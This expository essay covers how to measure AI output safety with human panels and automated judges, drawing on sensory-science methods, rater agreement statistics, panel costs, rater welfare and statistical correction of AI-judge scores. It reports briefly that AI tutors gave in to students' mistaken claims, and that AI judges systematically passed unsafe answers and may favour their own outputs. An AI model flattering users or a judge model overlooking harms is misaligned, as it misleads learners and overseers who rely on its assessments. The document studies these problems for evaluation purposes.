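Grouping people matters because an average can describe a product that nobody wants. In *Sensory perception and consumer acceptance of commercial and salt-reduced potato crisps*, consumers fell into three groups. The first (23%) preferred crisps with a strong potato flavour and plenty of salt, the second (46%) liked crispness, and the third (31%) disliked dark edges and the smell of oil.

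The public may also like what experts consider a fault. In *The Hedonext® Method*, 139 consumers chose among eight extra virgin olive oils that experts had described. On a map of the oils and their attributes, 104 of the consumers chose oils on the side where the undesirable attributes lay. The two groups can both be right, because the experts described which attributes the oils had and the consumers chose what they enjoyed.

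### A small preference map

Suppose a company tests four answers to a question about a painkiller. The trained panel records whether each answer states a dose and whether it includes an overdose warning. A representative sample then rates how acceptable each answer is, from 0 to 100. The ratings reveal two groups of people:

| Dose stated | Warning included | Group 1 (60% of people) | Group 2 (40% of people) | Overall average |
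|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Yes | No | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 80 | 62 |
| No | No | 20 | 50 | 32 |

With only two attributes, the company can link the panel's findings to the ratings without drawing a map. It gives each attribute the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

Group 1: acceptability = 20 + 40 × dose + 30 × warning

Group 2: acceptability = 50 − 40 × dose + 30 × warning

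Overall: acceptability = 32 + 8 × dose + 30 × warning

People care more about whether an answer includes the dose than whether it includes a warning, but they disagree about whether the dose should be there, so including it adds only eight points in the overall formula. Everyone prefers an answer with a warning, so the company can add one without taking sides. Training people won't settle whether the answer should also include the dose.

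Real ratings would not fit the formulas exactly, and the company would need many more answers than attributes. It should also check that the groups are real, because grouping software will find groups even in random ratings. It could form the groups using half the answers and test whether they predict the same people's ratings of the other half. A map with many attributes also loses detail. In *Consumer Preference of Traditional Korean Soy Sauce (Ganjang)*, the first two dimensions captured only 51% of the variation among 36 sauces.

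### Facts that contain values

Some attributes that look factual depend on an earlier decision about what matters:

| Attribute | What a rater can check | Where values enter |
|---|---|---|
| States a dose | Whether the text gives an amount and a frequency | Hardly at all |
| Omits a necessary warning | Whether the text contains each warning on a list | The choice of warnings for the list |
| Expresses contempt for a group | Whether the text uses insults or calls the group inferior | How to treat irony, quotation or an insult that the group uses about itself |
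| Could cause severe harm | Whether the text describes a particular injury or loss | How to compare different injuries, and whose risk to consider |

The panel leader can reduce the problem by replacing "necessary warning" with a dated list and recording who wrote it. For contempt, members of the group could help write the definition and examples. The values would remain, but people outside the company could see and challenge them.

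Even when harm is split into parts, people may still disagree about some of them. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe records of AI agents' work. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for the type of real-world harm, but only 67.3% for the more technical question of how the agent had failed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on medical AI, recommends reporting reliability separately for each criterion, which would show a panel leader where more training or a better definition is needed.

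Severity is especially hard to judge because it depends on who receives the answer. The dose in the example may be safe for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with liver disease. If one user in 100 has such a condition, a representative sample of 100 people will include about one such person, whose rating will barely affect the average. The company should recruit extra people from groups at greater risk and report their ratings separately. It also needs medical evidence, because people may not know they are at risk.

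Numerical severity scores also depend on a judgment about how much worse one harm is than another. In an example about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues worked with experts to convert four clinical levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose model A gives six answers at the second-lowest level and model B gives one at the highest. A scores 0.6 and B scores 1, so B looks worse. If the weights were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, A would score 2 and B would still score 1, so A would look worse. Even if a panel places every answer at the right level, the ranking of the models can still depend on who chose the weights.

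### When facts and a rule give the wrong verdict

A company could skip the public sample and apply a rule to the panel's findings, such as "a dose without a warning is unacceptable". Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of shortcut in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants saw the code and judged whether each item broke it. Others only reported whether the item had the features the code prohibited, and the researchers applied the code themselves.

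The shortcut produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was less than eight percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling people the purpose of the questions, for example that the meals should be healthy, did not remove the gap. Participants who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 prohibited features less often, so they seem to have perceived the facts differently when a verdict depended on them.

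These results are a good reason to measure acceptability directly. Preference mapping uses people's ratings to estimate how their verdicts relate to the facts, instead of assuming a rule. The results also suggest that panel members should record features without knowing which combinations will count against a model. The study doesn't establish whether people see facts more accurately with or without a verdict in mind, so planted features with known answers would still be needed to check the panel's accuracy.

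### Consistency with a policy and the policy's legitimacy

People with a shared policy can apply it fairly consistently. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), raters with a background in AI safety used written guidelines to judge AI models that handle both text and images. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.85 for one kind of safety and 0.74 for another. It fell to 0.63 for malicious image editing, where raters sometimes had to infer a harmful purpose from a small change in a picture. More practice or more information about the request might raise that figure.

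Such figures measure how consistently raters apply a policy, not whether the company should have it. Suppose the painkiller company prohibits any mention of doses. Its raters could identify every mention and reach a kappa of 1, even though 60% of the public in the example would rather have the information. The majority's preference doesn't settle whether the policy is right either, because the other 40% may include the people most likely to overdose. The policy's legitimacy depends on who wrote it, whether the people it affects had a say, and whether they can challenge it.

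The choice of answer key can determine which raters look worst. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of AI-generated images from a diverse crowd and from trained raters who followed guidelines. It measured how reliably a higher harm score from each demographic group corresponded to greater severity. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst when the trained raters' labels defined severity, but groups of Black raters did worst when the rest of the crowd defined it, even though the groups' ratings were the same in both comparisons. A panel leader who retrained the raters who did worst would therefore retrain different people depending on the answer key.

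Training raters, like selecting them for agreement, can build a developer's policy into a measurement that looks neutral. In the DICES conversations, the experts accepted replies that changed the subject, so a rater who objected to those replies would fail a test based on the experts' labels. After retraining, the objection would disappear from the data even though no one had addressed it.

A company could test whether teaching raters its policy changes what they say is acceptable by randomly assigning new raters to learn either the factual attributes of answers alone or the attributes and the policy. Before and after the course, both groups would rate how acceptable they personally found a set of answers. If only the raters who learned the policy moved towards it, the policy training had either changed their opinions or taught them what the company wanted to hear. Their later ratings of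 acceptability would not be independent evidence that the policy is right.

### One score or a distribution

For a factual attribute, a panel should normally report one result and its margin of error. If 20 raters are asked whether an answer states a dose, and 18 say no but two point to the sentence that states it, the panel should report "yes" rather than "10% yes", and the panel leader should correct the other 18.

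A panel should report the full distribution of its acceptability ratings when raters still disagree after they have seen the same facts and understood the question. Two answers can both average 3 out of 5, one because every rater finds it tolerable and the other because half the raters give it 1 and half give it 5. A company might release the first answer after small changes, but small changes to the second won't satisfy both groups of raters.

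A split in verdicts doesn't prove that people really disagree. Suppose 50 of 100 people call an answer unacceptable, and all 100 judge it again a month later without remembering it. If 45 people on each side repeat their verdict, most of them have stable opinions. If only 25 on each side do, the result is what we would expect from random answers. The split is 50 to 50 both times in either case, so the panel leader has to compare each person's two verdicts to tell the cases apart. People can also repeat a verdict because of the same misunderstanding, so the panel leader should ask some raters for their reasons.

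Usefully estimating how opinion is distributed takes many more raters per answer than most safety datasets have. If opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of about 100 people gives the share who object to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. With five people, the margin is about 44 points. A small group's majority vote also depends on who is chosen. If 40% of the public would call an answer unacceptable, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will do so 32% of the time.

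The company still has to decide whether to allow the answer, given the distribution of ratings. A rule that blocks answers only when most people object would allow this one, but a rule that blocks them when 30% object would not. The ratings don't show which rule is better, so the company should publish its rule and its reasons before it sees them.

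## Costs and the division of work with automated judges

Even a small trained panel takes hours of work to produce each result, and companies now leave most safety scoring to AI models. Which outputs people should still judge depends partly on the cost of a panel.

### Person-hours per result

Suppose a busy olive oil laboratory has ten tasters, within the usual range of 8 to 12. They work 100 days a year and taste the maximum of 12 samples a day, in three sessions of four. One sample a day is a hidden repeat and one a month is a reference oil, which leaves 1,088 ordinary oils a year. Assume a session takes an hour, the panel leader spends two hours on each session, and tasters stay for four years after 40 hours of training.

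Suppose six part-time raters judge 1,000 long records of AI agents' work, plus 50 repeats and 50 reference records with planted misconduct. Five raters read each record, which takes each of them an hour. Each reference record takes six hours to prepare, and the panel leader works one hour for every ten hours of reading. Raters stay for a year. Each rater trains for 160 hours, because a taster can try up to 160 samples in a 40-hour course, and practising on as many records would take a rater 160 hours at an hour each.

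| Person-hours a year | Olive oil panel | Agent-record panel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasting or reading, including checks | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| Panel leader | 600 | 550 |
| Training | 100 | 960 |
| Preparing reference records | Not counted | 300 |
| Total | 3,700 | 7,310 |
| Per ordinary oil or record | 3.4 | 7.3 |

Panels that assess fewer samples need more hours per result. The six panels that Barbieri and colleagues studied assessed between 125 and 1,800 samples a year. Under the same assumptions, a panel that scored 125 oils a year, three at a time with one repeat, would need about 5.2 hours per oil.

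Rating the agent records with five people per record would take 5,000 hours even without training, checks or a leader, so managing the panel adds 46%. Using three raters per record instead of five would save about as many hours as management adds. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the combined ratings of three people with an individual reliability of 0.7 are also more reliable than those of five people with 0.4. Panel management could therefore save about as many hours as it adds if it improved individual raters that much, but nobody has shown that it would.

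### Raters' health

These estimates leave out the effects of the work on raters. The best evidence comes from content moderators, who review disturbing posts on social media. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material every day were worse off than those who saw it less often.

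*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 26% of moderators in two samples scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and over 40% scored above the one for depression. In the US sample, moderators had much more severe symptoms than data labellers and technical support workers whose jobs did not routinely involve graphic content. That comparison included only 45 people, but it suggests that labelling data is not harmful in itself.

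*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found moderate-to-severe or severe distress in 55% of 134 current and former moderators in Africa. The rate was 78% among Meta moderators and 47% among TikTok moderators, but the survey can't cleanly separate the effect of the company from the effect of having left. All the Meta moderators had left their jobs, while most of the TikTok moderators were still working, and former moderators were more distressed overall.

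AI companies use similar labour. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help make ChatGPT safer. According to Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet*, OpenAI paid outsourced workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour, and moderation jobs in Africa are usually advertised as "customer support". *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains that red-teamers, who try to provoke models into harmful behaviour, also have to document what the models produce. People who review the results of automated attacks face similar exposure, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026).

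Text may distress people less than images do, so the rates for moderators may not apply to raters who only read. But distress could also affect the measurements, because some moderators report becoming desensitised, and a desensitised rater might gradually give lower harm scores. Turnover also raises costs. If the raters in the example left after six months instead of a year, the panel would need 8.3 hours per record.

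A panel leader should tell recruits what they will read before they accept the job, and limit how much of it they read each day. These limits require hiring and training more people. Companies should also pay people for the time they spend in training, since US data workers complain about unpaid training time in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

### Why models do most of the scoring

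*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 AI agents planned long computer tasks safely. Running each agent on 570 cases could produce 7,410 records. If each record took an hour to read, a panel with the time requirements above would need about 54,000 hours, or 30 people working full time for a year. The researchers used an AI model as the judge instead. Such judges are now the default for open-ended outputs, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

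*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used one automated judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to score ten safety benchmarks. If the judge tended to overlook a certain kind of harm, the tested model could look safer than it is on all ten, so good results would not be ten independent confirmations that the model is safe.

People still have to decide what counts as unsafe, label a sample to check the judge, and settle difficult cases. For LPS-Bench, two annotators independently labelled 216 records without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 210, and the judge matched 202 of those, or 96.2%. The researchers left out the six disputed records. If the agreed labels were correct, the judge's accuracy on all 216 would have been between 93.5% and 96.3%, depending on how many of those six it got right.

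Leaving out disputed cases therefore makes little difference here, but it would matter if annotators disagreed about 30% of the records. The judge's accuracy would then be measured only on the easier 70%, although the company would use the judge on all the records.

### When human labels are noisy

Suppose people correctly label 90% of answers as safe or unsafe, and an automated judge correctly labels 95%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 86% of answers. A perfect judge would agree with the people on 90% of answers, and a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as they did would agree on all of them.

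In *MUSE* (2026), agreement on one safety distinction (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61 between the automated judge and people, and 0.56 between two people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports 0.52 and 0.54, respectively, for a different task. Both judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so these figures can't show who was right when a judge and a person disagreed.

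*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined two AI judges that looked for unsupported claims. In about 9% of examples, the judges agreed with each other but not with the human label. When two people reviewed cases where a judge and the label conflicted, the judges' measured accuracy rose. Because the reviewers saw only these conflicts, they couldn't find cases where the judges and the original label were all wrong.

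*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a fairer design. People who did not see the original labels relabelled items that at least one of two judges had apparently got wrong, and a control sample that both had apparently got right. The difference between the judges remained, so label errors did not explain it.

Disputed labels can also lead a company to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five models as judges of toxic comments. A common validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. When a rater finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable but has to pick one, the label hides the rater's uncertainty. People and models may also choose differently in such cases. The researchers recommend letting raters select every answer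 they consider reasonable.

A judge with high overall agreement can also make errors that mostly go in one direction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 100 answers that a judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The judge agreed with their final labels 93% of the time, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had called an answer safe that the people labelled unsafe.

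Suppose this judge scores 10,000 answers from another model and flags 500. If the same proportions hold, about 495 of the flagged answers and 1,235 of the 9,500 passed answers are unsafe. The true rate of unsafe answers is then 17.3%, more than three times the 5% that the judge flagged.

### Clear cases for machines, uncertain cases for people

Olive oil researchers planned a similar division of work. In the OLEUM project, as Barbieri and colleagues describe it, rapid instruments would analyse each oil, and a statistical model would estimate its grade. Panels could then concentrate on the oils whose grades were uncertain. The panels' grades would calibrate the model, so it could reproduce any mistake the panels shared.

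Evaluators can send a case to human reviewers when an automated judge is unsure or when two judges disagree. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two AI judges assessed whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistaken claims. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. A rule that counted every disagreement as sycophancy would have matched the researchers' labels in 98% of these cases without anyone reading them.

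The researchers learned more from checking 100 random cases on which the judges agreed. They overturned ten of these verdicts, all of them passes. A company that sends people only the disagreements will miss such errors, so people should also check a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

That sample should be larger in areas where AI judges do badly. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harms such as violence. Including clear cases in the sample may also help prevent the drift that a changing mix of items can cause.

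### Combining many automated scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automated scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for yes-or-no verdicts:

corrected rate = judge's rate for all outputs − average of (judge's verdict − panel's verdict) in the human-labelled sample

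A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 outputs as harmful. The company randomly selects another 400 outputs from the same source, and both the judge and a panel label them:

| | Panel flags | Panel doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 70 | 10 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 30 | 290 |

The judge flags 80 of the 400 and the panel flags 100, so the judge's rate is five percentage points too low by the panel's standard. The corrected rate is 20% + 5% = 25%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.2 points. The panel's labels alone would also give 25%, but with a margin of 4.2 points. Without the judge, the panel would have to label about 720 outputs to reach a margin of 3.2 points. At 7.3 hours per output, using the judge saves roughly 2,300 hours.

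The saving depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the panel's. An inaccurate judge can make the estimate less precise than the panel's labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refined version of the method that addresses this by giving the judge's scores an adjustable weight. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even this version can do worse than human labels alone in small samples. If the data are normally distributed, it does worse unless the correlation between the judge's and the panel's scores is at least 1/√(n − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. This minimum is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.05 for 402.

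The human-labelled outputs also have to be representative. A company can't simply reuse the panel's labels for difficult cases, because the judge probably makes more mistakes on those. The company can select difficult cases more often if every output has a known chance of selection and it weights the results to correct for the unequal chances.

### A biased panel

Prediction-powered inference treats the panel's labels as correct. Suppose 30% of the outputs in the example are harmful, but the panel misses some and flags only 25%. The corrected estimate is then 25%, with a range of about 22% to 28%, which excludes the true rate. If the panel labelled 4,000 outputs, the margin would shrink to 1.2 points, but the estimate would still be 25%. Even if the judge had correctly flagged 30%, the method would have lowered its rate to 25%.

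*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes having experts review a random subset of the human-labelled items. Researchers use the experts' decisions to correct the other human labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the automated scores. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the experts' decisions alone. But the method treats the answer expert review would give as correct, so any bias the experts share remains.

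For some attributes, reference samples can provide an independent check. If a panel found only 83% of planted false statements and raised no false alarms, a company could divide a measured rate of 25% by 0.83 and estimate the true rate at 30%. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Disputed harms have no known correct answers to check against, so the corrected rate only estimates how the chosen panel would have judged all the outputs.

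### Shared errors and raters who use AI

An automated judge may have the same blind spots as the model it scores. For example, if both learned the same false medical claim, the judge will accept it as correct. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also lists, among the known biases of AI judges, a tendency to favour their own outputs.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% if they always make the same errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a way to combine imperfect labels without a human answer key, but the method requires the errors to be independent once researchers have accounted for the causes they can observe. Judges trained on similar text may not meet that condition.

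A human panel can reveal these shared errors, unless its members also rely on AI, as many of the crowd workers in the survey described earlier appeared to. Some studies openly use AI to help produce their reference labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested Chinese-language safety judges against labels that models helped to produce, and three experts checked samples of those labels. Any mistake the experts missed could make a judge prone to the same mistake look more accurate.

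When raters secretly copy the judge's verdicts, the result looks more precise but is less accurate. Suppose the raters in the numerical example copy the verdict on 60% of the outputs, chosen at random. Their disagreements with the judge fall from 40 to 16, and the correction shrinks from five points to two. The company then reports a harm rate of 22% instead of 25%, with a margin of error of 2.1 points instead of 3.2.

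A ban on all AI tools would be hard to enforce and could slow raters down when they check sources. The company could instead have raters record a verdict before they consult a model, then save both that verdict and any later change. It could also include reference texts that the automated judge is known to get wrong. If a rater repeats the judge's mistakes on these texts much more often than supervised raters do, the rater is probably copying a model's verdicts.
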